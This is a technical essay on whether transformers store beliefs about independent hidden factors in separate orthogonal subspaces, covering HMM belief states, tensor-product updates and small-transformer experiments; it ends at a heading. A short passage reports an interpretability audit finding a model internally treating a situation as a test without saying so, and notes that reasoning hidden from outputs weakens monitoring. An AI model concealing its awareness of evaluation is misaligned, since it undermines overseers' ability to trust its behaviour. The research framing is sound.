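# Factored representations in neural networks, and whether their subspaces can be found without supervision

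## What would it mean for a network to store the parts of the world separately?

In a factored representation, a neural network stores its estimates of several independent things in separate, mutually perpendicular parts of its internal state. When a language model processes a diary, for example, the weather that day and the writer's mood both affect which words come next, though the diary may state neither outright. The model's internal numbers could carry one combined estimate that covers every pairing of weather and mood, or separate estimates of the weather and the mood. Researchers can measure this difference in small networks. A harder question is whether someone who sees only the internal numbers, with no list of what the model keeps track of, could work out where each estimate is stored.

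### Vectors in the residual stream

Almost every large language model is a transformer, a kind of neural network that learns chiefly by predicting the next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. The network reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might follow. Training then adjusts the network's weights to raise the probability of the token that did follow. Nobody labels the weather or the mood in the text, so if the network comes to encode them, it does so because they help with prediction.

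A transformer keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token position. Each layer reads the list and adds its output to it, and after the last layer the network turns the result into probabilities for the next token. The numbers in the stream at one layer and one position, for one input, are called an activation. An activation of 64 numbers is a point in 64-dimensional space, so running thousands of texts through the network gives a cloud of thousands of points.

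A subspace is a set of vectors in that space that is closed under addition and scaling, such as a line or plane through the origin, or a higher-dimensional equivalent. Two subspaces are orthogonal if every vector in one is perpendicular to every vector in the other, so moving within one does not change the position along the other. If the weather estimate varies along one line and the mood estimate along a perpendicular line, changing the mood estimate does not change the weather estimate.

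Principal component analysis (PCA) can measure how many dimensions a cloud of activations uses. It centres the cloud, finds the direction in which the points vary most, then finds the direction of greatest remaining variation perpendicular to the first, and so on. If ten directions account for 95% of the variance in a 64-dimensional space, the centred cloud lies close to a ten-dimensional subspace. PCA needs no labels, which makes it attractive here, but it ranks directions only by variance. If weather and mood vary equally, the first principal component could be half weather and half mood.

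### Beliefs about a hidden state

The theory behind factored representations starts from the hidden Markov model (HMM), a process that moves at random among hidden states and emits a visible token at each move. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates HMMs with the zero-one-random process, which emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats. This process has three hidden states. From S0 it emits a 0 and moves to S1; from S1 it emits a 1 and moves to SR; from SR it emits a 0 or a 1 with equal probability and returns to S0.

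An observer who knows these rules but arrives in the middle of a sequence has to infer the state from the tokens. What the observer has at any moment is a belief state: a probability for each hidden state, given the tokens so far. ("Belief" is a term from probability theory here and implies nothing about a mind.)

Before any token arrives, each state has probability 1/3. If the first token is a 1, S0 cannot have emitted it. S1 always emits a 1, so it contributes 1/3, and the process would now be in SR. SR emits a 1 half the time, so it contributes 1/6, and the process would now be in S0. Dividing both by their sum, 1/2, gives probabilities of 2/3 for SR and 1/3 for S0. If the second token is also a 1, the process must have been in SR, because S0 cannot emit a 1, and it must now be in S0. If the second token is a 0 instead, either state could have emitted it, and the belief splits evenly between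 S0 and S1.

The general rule takes one line. Write the belief as a row of probabilities η. For each token x, let the matrix T^(x) hold the chances of emitting x while passing from each state to each other state. The new belief is then

η′ = η T^(x) / (η T^(x) **1**)

where **1** is a column of ones, so that the denominator is just the total probability of seeing x. Applied to a few short sequences, the rule gives these beliefs and forecasts:

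| Tokens so far | S0 | S1 | SR | Chance that the next token is 0 | Chance that the one after is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

Seeing nothing, seeing "1, 0" and seeing "0, 1" all lead to the same forecast, that the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The beliefs still differ, and the last column shows why this matters. A network that kept only its next-token probabilities would lose information it needs one step later. Shai and colleagues therefore predicted that a transformer trained on such data would represent the whole belief state in its activations.

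### The fractal of 2024

A belief over three states consists of three probabilities that add up to one, so it corresponds to a point in a triangle, with certainty at the corners. The main test used a three-state process called Mess3, which emits the tokens A, B and C. Its belief states form a fractal inside the triangle, because each token updates the belief by its own fixed mapping of the triangle into itself, and these mappings are applied repeatedly. The team trained a transformer with a 64-dimensional residual stream on Mess3 sequences. They labelled each activation with the belief an ideal observer would hold after the same tokens, then used ordinary linear regression to predict the beliefs from the activations. The fractal appeared in a plane of the final layer.

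A regression with 64 inputs could produce a spurious pattern, so the controls matter. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the beliefs still formed the fractal but no longer matched their inputs, and the regression placed every point at the centre of the triangle. A regression fitted on 20% of the data still reproduced the fractal on the other 80%. The researchers also tested a process with 36 belief states, many of which share a next-token forecast. Distances between the transformer's representations tracked distances between beliefs (R², the share of variance explained, was 0.95) far better than distances between forecasts (0.31). They found this only after joining the activations of all layers, because no single layer contained the full geometry.

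These processes were tiny, with three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. The experiments showed that beliefs can be read off the activations, but not that the network computes with them. Later work has moved towards ordinary language models. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, prompted six open-source models with sequences from 40 HMMs and recovered the belief states linearly, with peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99. When they intervened on the subspace they had found, the models predicted about as well as untouched ones, while control interventions substantially damaged predictions. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) extends the result to a network trained on readable text with an artificial eight-state variable hidden in it. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) leaves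 open whether models represent beliefs about natural language's own variables, such as discourse mode or syntactic role, in the same way. Its search found one candidate supported by both prediction and intervention.

Shai and colleagues also anticipated that a belief over every hidden state behind real text would need more dimensions than the residual stream has. A network that represents such a belief must therefore compress it, and one way to do so is to store the parts of the world separately.

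### Two hidden things, together or apart

In the diary example, suppose the weather is either wet or dry and the mood is either good or bad. A joint representation stores a probability for each of the four combinations. Because these probabilities add up to one, only three can vary freely, so the possible beliefs form a tetrahedron with one combination at each corner. A factored representation stores the probability of wet weather along one line and the probability of a bad mood along a perpendicular line.

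Suppose that, given the diary so far, rain is 60% likely, a bad mood is 30% likely, and the two are independent. The joint belief then gives 18% to rain with a bad mood, 42% to rain with a good one, 12% to dry weather with a bad mood and 28% to dry weather with a good one. All four figures can be calculated from the two separate probabilities, so the joint belief adds no information. But the two layouts produce different shapes. In the factored layout, the activations fill a flat rectangle, and PCA finds two dimensions. In the joint layout, the same beliefs lie on a saddle-shaped surface inside the tetrahedron. This surface doesn't fit in a plane, so PCA finds three dimensions.

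The two layouts differ by only one dimension here, but the difference grows quickly as factors are added. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) used data built from five hidden factors, for which the joint layout takes 242 dimensions and the factored layout takes 10, and found that small transformers settle close to 10. However, the factored layout loses information when beliefs about the factors depend on each other. For example, if a sentence in the diary reveals that either it is raining or the writer is gloomy, but not which, two separate numbers can't express what the sentence conveyed.

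### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Most research in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, has started from a different idea, called superposition. A 64-dimensional space can hold only 64 mutually perpendicular directions, but many more that are nearly perpendicular. A network that needs thousands of features, with only a few active at a time, can therefore give them overlapping directions with only a little interference. Superposition became popular as an explanation of polysemantic neurons, single units that respond to unrelated things. A well-known one in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

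Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, still start from superposition, but the idea is somewhat less widely accepted than it was. Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that the field, himself included, misread the original evidence, and estimates that roughly 90% of the neuron responses he audited in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. Both results concern neurons, but a transformer layer typically has several times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so directions in the stream may have to overlap even if every neuron is interpretable.

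A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second model, trained to undo superposition. It learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation as a sum of a few of them. Training rewards an accurate rebuild and penalises the use of many entries at a time. Each entry, or latent, should ideally correspond to one feature. An SAE needs no labels, which makes it a candidate for finding factors, but each latent is a single direction that is inactive most of the time, whereas a belief about Mess3 takes up a whole plane and has some value at every token. Simplex, the research organisation that Adam Shai and Paul Riechers founded, wrote in a 2025 progress report that it saw no reason why geometry of this kind should not be a major part of computation in large models. If that is right, an SAE will tend to split a factor across several latents.

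### Finding the subspaces without labels

Shai and colleagues (2026) located their factor subspaces using knowledge that nobody has for real text. They built the data themselves, so they knew the correct belief about each factor after every sequence and could fit a regression to it. They could also hold four factors' contributions to the tokens fixed, let the fifth vary, and run PCA to find the directions in which the activations changed. A researcher studying a commercial language model has neither the list of factors nor a way to freeze all but one of them. Shai and colleagues therefore end the paper by calling for new tools that can find the subspaces from activations alone, without supervision.

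Tools that find subspaces without supervision would let researchers study a network a few dimensions at a time and trace how information passes from one subspace to another. They would also indicate which behaviours can be adjusted independently, since an edit confined to one subspace should not change an orthogonal one. For safety work, the main benefit is that the search needs no labels, because a labelled search finds only what somebody thought to label. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe an audit of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Their tool found cases where the activations represented the situation as a test but the model's output did not mention it. The tool trains one copy of the language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild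 the activation from the description, so it does not look for subspaces.

That approach fits a wider change of direction. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey reported that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted its focus over the past year. Its long-term aim had been to understand networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It now favours work likely to affect AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their output may catch less misbehaviour, and the team increasingly has to investigate it after the fact. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) had described a similar shift at Google DeepMind a year earlier.

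A method for finding factor subspaces therefore has to compete with tools that describe activations in plain English, though none of this is evidence about whether the subspaces exist. Lindsey's first reason arguably strengthens the case for searching for them, since researchers have more reason to read a model's activations if it does more of its reasoning there.

### Existence, identifiability and recovery

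The phrase "finding factor subspaces without supervision" covers three separate questions. One is whether the subspaces exist, that is, whether a trained network puts its estimates of separate factors in separate orthogonal subspaces. Researchers can test this directly with artificial data, but not with ordinary text. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, warns against assuming tidy linear structure. He trained a single steering vector, a direction added to a model's activations to change its behaviour, and it induced four different tasks at four different strengths.

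Even if the subspaces exist, they may not be identifiable from the activations, because another way of dividing the space may fit them equally well. In the diary example, if the activations fill a rectangle, its edges show the directions of the two axes. If they instead form a round blob, densest in the middle and equally spread in all directions, any pair of perpendicular lines describes it equally well, and no amount of data or computing power will reveal which direction represents the weather.

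Another question is recovery, or whether a practical algorithm can find the subspaces in a space of thousands of dimensions, with finite data and no information about how many factors there are or how large each one is. An algorithm can fail even when the activations determine the subspaces, so an unsuccessful search does not show that they are absent. Success is just as hard to judge from the output, because a program that divides activation space into blocks will return blocks whether or not the network has any factored structure, and those blocks may look reasonable.

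## When can beliefs about several hidden parts be stored separately without losing information?

Separate estimates of the diarist's weather and mood lose no information only while the two are independent given the text so far. Whether they stay independent depends on how each new token changes the beliefs, which depends on the process that generates the text. Shai and colleagues (2026) give a condition on this process under which separate beliefs are always enough.

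### The predictive vector

Their theory covers a slightly larger class of processes than HMMs. A generalised hidden Markov model (GHMM) consists of a set of tokens, a space of d-dimensional vectors, a starting vector η₀ in that space, and a d × d matrix T^(x), or operator, for each token x. Multiplying these together gives the probability of any sequence:

P(x₁, x₂, …, x_ℓ) = η₀ T^(x₁) T^(x₂) … T^(x_ℓ) **1**

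An HMM is a GHMM in which the entries of η₀ and T^(x) are probabilities and **1** is a column of ones. In general, the vectors and matrices may contain negative numbers, as long as the resulting sequence probabilities are valid, and **1** is a fixed column vector that the sum of all the T^(x) leaves unchanged. With a large enough vector space, a GHMM can generate any distribution over token sequences.

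No HMM with finitely many states generates the Bloch Walk, a process that emits four tokens, but a GHMM with three-dimensional vectors does. Its vector starts at [1, 0, 0]. With the settings that Shai and colleagues use, one token moves the vector to [1, 0, 0.6] and another to [1, 0, −0.6]. The first entry stays at 1, and the other two vary within a disc.

After some context, the predictive vector η is the product of η₀ and the operators for the tokens so far, normalized so that η**1** = 1. For an HMM this is the belief state, and each new token updates it by the rule given earlier. The probability of any continuation is η times the operators of that continuation times **1**, so if two contexts have the same predictive vector, every continuation is equally likely after either one. Because η**1** = 1, a d-dimensional predictive vector varies in only d − 1 dimensions.

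### One operator per factor

The tensor product, with the symbol ⊗, multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of another. For the weather and mood beliefs in the diary,

[0.6, 0.4] ⊗ [0.3, 0.7] = [0.18, 0.42, 0.12, 0.28]

which is the joint belief over the four combinations. Call any joint belief of this form a product belief. The tensor product of two matrices works the same way. If one matrix holds the chances of weather changes and the other holds the chances of mood changes, their tensor product holds the chance of every combined change, each found by multiplying two numbers.

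Shai and colleagues define a GHMM as conditionally independent if the operator for every token is a tensor product of one operator per factor:

T^(x) = T₁^(x) ⊗ T₂^(x) ⊗ … ⊗ T_N^(x)

This condition is weaker than independence. The factors may influence one another, provided that someone who knows the token can update the belief about each factor without using the beliefs about the others. The definition also doesn't require the factors to be visible in the tokens. In the paper's examples, each factor emits its own "sub-token", and the observed token is an arbitrary label for the combination. A network that receives label 347 has no indication that it stands for, say, sub-token 2 from one factor and sub-token 0 from another.

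The paper's smallest example has two factors, each with two hidden states, called U and V here. A factor in U always emits a 1, then either stays in U or moves to V. A factor in V either emits a 0 and returns to U, or emits a 1 and stays in V. Shai and colleagues leave the probabilities of these moves open, and they are all set to one half here for simplicity. The tokens A, B, C and D stand for the sub-token pairs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1).

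In the long run each factor spends half its time in each state, so an observer starts with the belief [1/2, 1/2] about both. Suppose the first token is B, which means that factor 1 emitted a 0 and factor 2 emitted a 1. Factor 1 can emit a 0 only by moving from V to U, so the belief about it becomes [1, 0]. Factor 2 started in U with probability 1/2. In that case it was certain to emit a 1 and is now equally likely to be in U or V, which adds 1/4 to each. The probability that it started in V and emitted a 1 is 1/4, and in that case it is still in V. The totals are 1/4 for U and 1/2 for V, which normalize to [1/3, 2/3].

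The joint calculation gives the same answer. It starts with probability 1/4 on each of the pairs UU, UV, VU and VV. Only VU and VV can produce a B, and updating from those two pairs gives weights of 1/16 on UU, 2/16 on UV and 0 on VU and VV. Normalising gives [1/3, 2/3, 0, 0], which equals [1, 0] ⊗ [1/3, 2/3].

### Why product beliefs stay products

The agreement is no accident of this example. It comes from a rule of tensor products:

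(η₁ ⊗ η₂)(T₁ ⊗ T₂) = (η₁T₁) ⊗ (η₂T₂)

On the left, the entry for ending in the pair (i′, j′) is the sum of η₁(i) η₂(j) T₁(i, i′) T₂(j, j′) over all starting pairs (i, j). Each term is the product of a factor that depends only on i and a factor that depends only on j, so the double sum equals a sum over i times a sum over j. These two sums are the entries on the right.

The update also divides by a total. The vector **1** is itself a tensor product, **1**₁ ⊗ **1**₂, so by the same rule the total is the product of the two factors' totals. Each factor can therefore take its own share of the division:

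η′ = [η₁T₁ / (η₁T₁**1**₁)] ⊗ [η₂T₂ / (η₂T₂**1**₂)]

The new belief is again a product, and each factor's part depends only on the token and the old belief about that factor. The argument works for any number of factors. Applying it to each token in turn shows that if the starting belief and every operator are products, the belief is a product after every possible context (Proposition 2.2 of the paper).

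### The lossless map and its savings

Separate beliefs can be computed from a joint belief by addition. The probability that factor 1 is in U is the probability of UU plus that of UV, and similarly for factor 2. Each factor's two probabilities add up to one, so a single number per factor is enough. Shai and colleagues use half the difference between the two probabilities. After token B this is 1/2 for factor 1 and −1/6 for factor 2, which together give a point in a square that runs from −1/2 to 1/2 on each side. Factors with more states need more numbers, and the factored representation stores each factor's numbers in a subspace orthogonal to the others.

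Turning each number back into a pair of probabilities and taking the tensor product of the pairs recovers every product belief exactly, which is what "lossless linear map" means in Theorem 2.3. It doesn't recover other beliefs. For example, the joint beliefs [1/2, 0, 0, 1/2] and [1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4] both map to the centre of the square, although the factors are always in the same state in the first and are independent in the second.

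For factors with d₁, …, d_N dimensions, the two layouts need

- joint: (d₁ × d₂ × … × d_N) − 1 dimensions
- factored: (d₁ − 1) + (d₂ − 1) + … + (d_N − 1) dimensions.

With N three-state factors, these come to 3^N − 1 and 2N:

| Three-state factors | Joint dimensions | Factored dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | 26 | 6 |
| 5 | 242 | 10 |
| 10 | 59,048 | 20 |
| 20 | 3,486,784,400 | 40 |

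A residual stream with a few thousand dimensions has no room for the joint layout of even ten such factors.

The map from a joint belief to the belief about each factor is linear, so a linear regression can recover the belief about each factor as easily from a joint representation as from a factored one. Finding that every factor is linearly decodable therefore doesn't show which representation the network uses. Distinguishing the two requires measuring the shape of the activations, such as the number of dimensions they occupy.

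Separate storage also requires an extra computation, even when it loses no information. In the joint layout, the probability of the next token is a linear function of the stored vector. In the factored layout, it is a product of one linear function per factor, so the network has to multiply somewhere between storing the beliefs and predicting the next token. This needn't be hard for a transformer, because its last step exponentiates a score for each token, and exponentiating a sum of scores gives a product.

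### What noise does

Suppose now that the tokens pass through an unreliable channel. Half the time, a token arrives intact. Otherwise the channel replaces it with one of the four tokens, drawn uniformly at random. The observer knows how the channel works but can't tell whether a given token was replaced.

The first token is again a B. The factors produce a B with probability 3/16, so an intact B has probability 1/2 × 3/16 = 3/32. A B from the channel has probability 1/2 × 1/4 = 4/32. The token is therefore genuine with probability 3/7. If it is genuine, the belief should be [1/3, 2/3, 0, 0], as before. If it is noise, it reveals nothing, and the belief should stay at [1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4]. The weighted average is

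3/7 × [1/3, 2/3, 0, 0] + 4/7 × [1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4] = [2, 3, 1, 1] / 7

The separate beliefs that follow from this are [5/7, 2/7] for factor 1 and [3/7, 4/7] for factor 2. Multiplying them gives [15, 20, 6, 8]/49, which is close to the true belief but not equal to it:

| | UU | UV | VU | VV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True joint belief | 14/49 | 21/49 | 7/49 | 7/49 |
| Product of the separate beliefs | 15/49 | 20/49 | 6/49 | 8/49 |

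The two factors still run independently, but beliefs about them have become linked because the observer doesn't know whether the B was genuine or noise. A genuine B would have left factor 1 in U, so if factor 1 is in V, the B was noise and gave no evidence about factor 2. The chance that factor 2 is in U is 2/5 if factor 1 is in U and 1/2 if factor 1 is in V, a dependence that is lost if the observer stores only one probability for each factor.

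Total correlation measures how much they leave out. It is the relative entropy (also known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence) between the joint belief and the product of its separate parts:

C = Σ P(s₁, s₂) ln [ P(s₁, s₂) / (P(s₁) P(s₂)) ]

where the sum runs over the four pairs. It is zero if the belief is a product and positive otherwise, and with two factors it equals their mutual information. Here

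C = 2/7 ln(14/15) + 3/7 ln(21/20) + 1/7 ln(7/6) + 1/7 ln(7/8) ≈ 0.0041 nats

A nat is the unit of information used with natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits. Of all product beliefs, the product of the separate parts is the closest to the true belief in relative entropy.

This loss is very small. The total correlation also limits how much replacing the true belief with the product at this point can worsen the forecast of the whole future, because running two beliefs through the same process can't make them easier to tell apart. The expected loss for the next token alone is even smaller, about 0.00006 nats over all four tokens. The true belief gives token A a probability of 14.3%, and the product gives it 14.5%. It is not obvious whether a network would use extra dimensions to avoid so small a loss.

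More noise does not always mean more correlation. The belief after the B is a product if the channel never interferes, and it stays a product if the channel always interferes, because the tokens then carry no information. Correlation comes from uncertainty between these two cases, because an average of two product beliefs is generally not a product. Uncertainty about which of several sources is producing the text can also create correlation.

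(Anyone checking these figures against the paper should note that its appendix defines the noise slightly differently from its main text. There the channel always substitutes some other token, which would give a belief of [3, 4, 2, 2]/11. That isn't a product belief either.)

### Factors that depend on each other

Independent factors are unlikely to model real text well. In a diary, for example, the weather affects the writer's mood, and the mood affects what happens next. The condition for storing beliefs separately still allows a good deal of dependence between factors, as long as they affect each other only through what they emit.

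We can modify the example so that factor 2 depends on what factor 1 emits. Factor 2 behaves as before when factor 1 emits a 0, but when factor 1 emits a 1, factor 2 moves from U to V with probability 1/4 and from V to U with probability 3/4. The factors are no longer independent, but the token still reveals both sub-tokens, so an observer always knows which rule factor 2 followed. The operator for token B is still the tensor product of factor 1's operator for a 0 and factor 2's operator for a 1 under its original rule. If factor 2's rule depended on factor 1's hidden state instead, the observer would have to average over the possibilities, and the product form would generally be lost.

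*From monoliths to modules* (Boyd, Nowak and colleagues, 2025) proves the general version for transducers, which are HMMs that also take an input at each step. Feeding the output of one transducer into another gives a larger transducer whose operator is the tensor product of their operators. Repeating this step extends the result to any network of transducers without loops, in which each part may respond to the outputs of all the parts before it. The paper's running example is an imaginary Mars rover. Its motor commands change its position, which determines the camera's view. The commands don't affect the weather, which determines the sunlight. The motors and the sunlight together determine the battery's charge. A single model would need one memory for position, weather and charge together, whereas the network has a small memory for each.

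Boyd and colleagues mainly study the reverse problem of taking such a process apart. Given several recorded streams, their procedure finds the smallest group of streams that the remaining ones could drive, removes that group as a module, and repeats. One group could drive another if the past of the supposed output carries no information about the future of the supposed input beyond what the input's own past carries. For example, past battery voltages add nothing to a forecast of sunlight based on past sunlight, so sunlight can be the input and voltage the output. Past sunlight does help to forecast voltage, even given past voltages, so voltage cannot be the input and sunlight the output. Some parts cannot be separated. When Boyd and colleagues add a heating system to the rover, the heater needs battery power and the battery's efficiency depends on temperature, so the procedure leaves the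 two in one module.

This procedure for finding the factors wouldn't work on a language model as it stands. It requires streams that have already been recorded separately, but text is a single stream of tokens. Its tests need joint probabilities over long histories, which can be intractable to compute. When several groups tie for smallest, the answer may depend on which one the procedure removes first. Boyd and colleagues did not try it on data or on a trained network.

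That paper left open the case of loops. *Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) addresses it with two agents, each of which responds to the other's last action. The joint belief is still a product of separate beliefs about each agent, but one factor is somewhat larger because it must also cover the action that agent has chosen but not yet shown. If both agents have three hidden states and the agent with the unshown action has three possible actions, the factors have sizes 3 and 9. The joint layout needs 3 × 9 − 1 = 26 dimensions, while the factored layout needs 2 + 8 = 10.

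Ehrlich and colleagues also prove that any process with two streams can be described as a loop of this kind. The existence of a factored description is therefore not evidence that the world has real parts. Such evidence depends on whether the factors are small compared with the most compact single description of the process. The same loop also has several valid factored descriptions, depending for instance on which agent is treated as moving first, and Ehrlich and colleagues leave open which of them a transformer would tend to use.

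### Hidden outputs and correlated starts

All of this depends on the observer seeing what the factors emit. If the observer in the modified two-factor example starts from the belief [1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4] and sees only factor 2's sub-token, a 1, the full token could have been B or D. Each would have led to a product belief, [1/3, 2/3, 0, 0] after B and [3, 2, 6, 4]/15 after D. The observer has to average these with weights 2/7 and 5/7, which gives [5, 6, 6, 4]/21. In a product belief over two two-state factors, the first entry times the last equals the second times the third. Here those products are 20/441 and 36/441, so the averaged belief is not a product belief.

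An observer can need more dimensions to track a process when they see less of it. In one pair of interacting agents that Ehrlich and colleagues analysed, an observer who sees both agents' tokens can keep a factored belief in 8 dimensions. If either agent's tokens are hidden, the observer must track a joint belief in about 22. This is a concern for ordinary text, which leaves out much of what the parts of the world "emit".

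The starting belief must be a product too. An observer who arrives in the middle of a sequence starts from the long-run frequencies of the joint states. In the modified example these are [5, 3, 6, 2]/16, which is not a product, because factor 2's past behaviour depended on factor 1's. The total correlation is about 0.009 nats, and until it disappears, an observer who stores only separate beliefs has slightly wrong probabilities. Shai and colleagues avoid the problem by starting from a product belief, and they point out that initial correlations generically fade as tokens arrive. In the modified example, a single token D reduces the total correlation to about 0.0002 nats, and any other token removes it altogether, because a sub-token 0 reveals the state of the factor that emitted it.

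### The Factored World Hypothesis

These results are about probability and don't depend on neural networks. They show that separate storage is possible for a broad class of processes, and how many dimensions it saves. They don't show that a network will use it, because a network with enough dimensions for the joint layout can predict equally well with either layout.

Shai and colleagues therefore state the claim about networks as a separate conjecture, the Factored World Hypothesis. According to this, transformers have an inductive bias towards factored representations, which means that training tends to lead them there even when other solutions fit the data as well or better. They derive three predictions:

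- **Dimension.** With conditionally independent factors, the activations should concentrate in as many dimensions as the factored layout needs.
- **Orthogonality.** Those dimensions should divide into one subspace per factor, each orthogonal to the rest.
- **Preference.** Both should hold even in a network with ample room for the joint layout, and also when the data doesn't factor exactly, so that separate storage costs some accuracy.

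The predicted dimension count follows from Theorem 2.3 if a network stores separate beliefs and little else, but the predicted orthogonality does not. If the weather estimate lies along one line and the mood estimate along another at 60 degrees to it, the pair takes up two dimensions and loses no information, just as it would with lines at right angles. Perpendicular subspaces make each factor easier to read and edit without disturbing the others, which may lead training to produce them, but showing this would require a separate argument.

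Shai and colleagues argue that models trained on massive datasets will be under extreme pressure to factor, because the joint layout would never fit. I find no error in the arithmetic behind the claim that it wouldn't fit.

As the table above shows, ten three-state factors are already too many for a joint layout. But the argument doesn't establish what replaces that layout. A network with too few dimensions could also ignore some factors, or keep joint beliefs about a few closely linked ones and separate beliefs about the rest. Nor does the argument apply to a small network with dimensions to spare, the case in which the hypothesis makes its boldest prediction.

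The wording also differs between versions of the paper. In the abstract of the February 2026 preprint, Shai and colleagues write that networks favour factored representations early in training, even when noise or hidden dependencies spoil the factoring, and they attribute this to an inductive bias. In the abstract listed for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, they no longer mention a bias. They report that networks learn factored representations when the factors are conditionally independent, and gradually expand into more dimensions when they are not.

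## Do trained networks put independent factors in orthogonal subspaces?

Shai and colleagues tested the Factored World Hypothesis by training small transformers on sequences from five hidden factors and comparing the activations with the joint and factored layouts. When the factors were independent, the activations were close to the factored layout, though it is less clear why.

### The five-factor experiment

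Three of the factors are copies of Mess3, the process behind the 2024 fractal. At each step, a Mess3 factor stays in its hidden state with probability 0.7 or moves to one of the other two, with probability 0.15 each. It then emits the sub-token that matches its new state with probability 0.6, or one of the other two sub-tokens, with probability 0.2 each. The other two factors are Bloch Walks, with four sub-tokens each. Each combination of five sub-tokens has its own token, which makes 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 432 tokens, and the network receives only these.

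The main network is a transformer with four layers, three attention heads per layer and a 120-dimensional residual stream. The team trained it to predict the next token in sequences of eight tokens, with 25,000 new sequences at every training step. The theory predicts 10 dimensions for the factored layout (two per factor) and 242 for the joint layout. Joint beliefs vary much more in some directions than others, so 135 principal components would account for 95% of their variance.

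### What linear regression recovers

Shai and colleagues first checked that the network represents the beliefs. As in the 2024 study, they fitted a linear regression from activations to true beliefs. Here they used the activations after the last layer to predict the beliefs about all five factors, joined into one vector. They used cross-validation to choose how many weak directions in the activations to ignore. The part of the linear map that predicts the belief about one factor picks out a few directions in activation space, which serve as an estimate of that factor's subspace.

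The map recovered the belief geometry of all five factors, and its error fell steadily during training. But a regression would also succeed if the network used the joint layout, and it can do well even on an untrained network. In one set-up, Ehrlich and colleagues fitted similar regressions to a transformer with random weights and recovered the beliefs about both factors with an R² of at least 0.83. Training raised this to 0.998. Their sequences were also eight tokens long, and a random network mixes recent tokens into its activations, which may be enough for a rough estimate of the beliefs.

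### How many dimensions the activations use

The number of dimensions is a better test. Before training, it took about 100 principal components to account for 95% of the variance in the five-factor network's activations. Early in training this number fell below 10, then rose and levelled off at 11.

Eleven is close to the factored prediction and far from the joint one, but a stream of 120 numbers cannot hold 135 components anyway. Wider networks are therefore more informative. Shai and colleagues also trained transformers with a stream of 480 numbers, about twice what the full joint layout needs, and got similar results. Longer sequences, of 33 and 101 tokens, made no meaningful difference either.

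### Varying one factor at a time

A total of 11 dimensions doesn't show how they divide among the factors. For this the team used what they call a vary-one analysis, which works as follows for each factor:

1. Fix a sequence of sub-tokens for each of the other four factors.
2. Generate many sub-token sequences for the chosen factor, combine each with the fixed ones into observed tokens, and run the results through the network.
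3. Subtract the average activation of this batch. The four fixed factors contributed the same thing throughout, so this removes their contribution.
4. Repeat with many other fixed sequences, pool the centred activations and run PCA. The leading components span the candidate subspace.

In a factored layout, varying one factor moves the activation within the same plane regardless of the other four factors, so the pooled activations should have two dimensions. In a joint layout, the direction of movement depends on the beliefs about the other four, so the pooled activations could span as many as 2 × 3⁴ = 162 dimensions.

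For every factor, the first two components carried much more variance than the rest. Two of the factors, which are the Bloch Walks by the paper's numbering, needed four components to reach 95% of the variance. The number of components needed for each of the five factors adds up to 14, while the combined data need 12. Shai and colleagues interpret this near match as approximate orthogonality, but it supports only a weaker conclusion, because dimensions add up whenever subspaces share no direction, even if they aren't orthogonal.

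The angles themselves are better evidence. For two k-dimensional subspaces, the paper defines

overlap = (cos² θ₁ + … + cos² θ_k) / k

where θ₁ is the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other, θ₂ is the smallest angle among the directions perpendicular to that pair, and so on. The overlap is 0 for orthogonal subspaces and 1 for identical ones. It was substantial before training and dropped markedly for all ten pairs of factors, but only in the first two components of each. The remaining components carry little variance and went on overlapping.

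Chance is unlikely to explain why the five planes are nearly orthogonal. The trained network's activations occupy only about 12 dimensions, where two random planes would have an average overlap of 2/12, or about 0.17. In 120 dimensions, the average would be 2/120, or less than 0.02, so low overlap would be expected by chance.

The separation starts at the embedding, the table that turns each token into a vector before the first layer. The table's singular values measure how far its vectors spread along each of a set of perpendicular directions, and after training only about 12 were non-negligible. We would expect 12 if the three sub-tokens of each Mess3 factor formed a triangle (two dimensions), the four sub-tokens of each Bloch Walk formed a tetrahedron (three dimensions), and all these shapes were at right angles to one another. Successive pairs of principal components also sorted the tokens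 by sub-token.

A separate group saw something similar in much smaller networks. Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes*, trained 45 transformers, each with a 16-dimensional residual stream, on triplets of tokens. Each token represented a variable (the cause or one of its two effects) and its value (plus or minus). Each main direction of variation in the trained embeddings lined up mostly with one aspect of this design, such as the variable or its value. But each triplet has only one cause to infer, so the experiment doesn't test whether a network stores several beliefs separately.

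### Where the true factors came in

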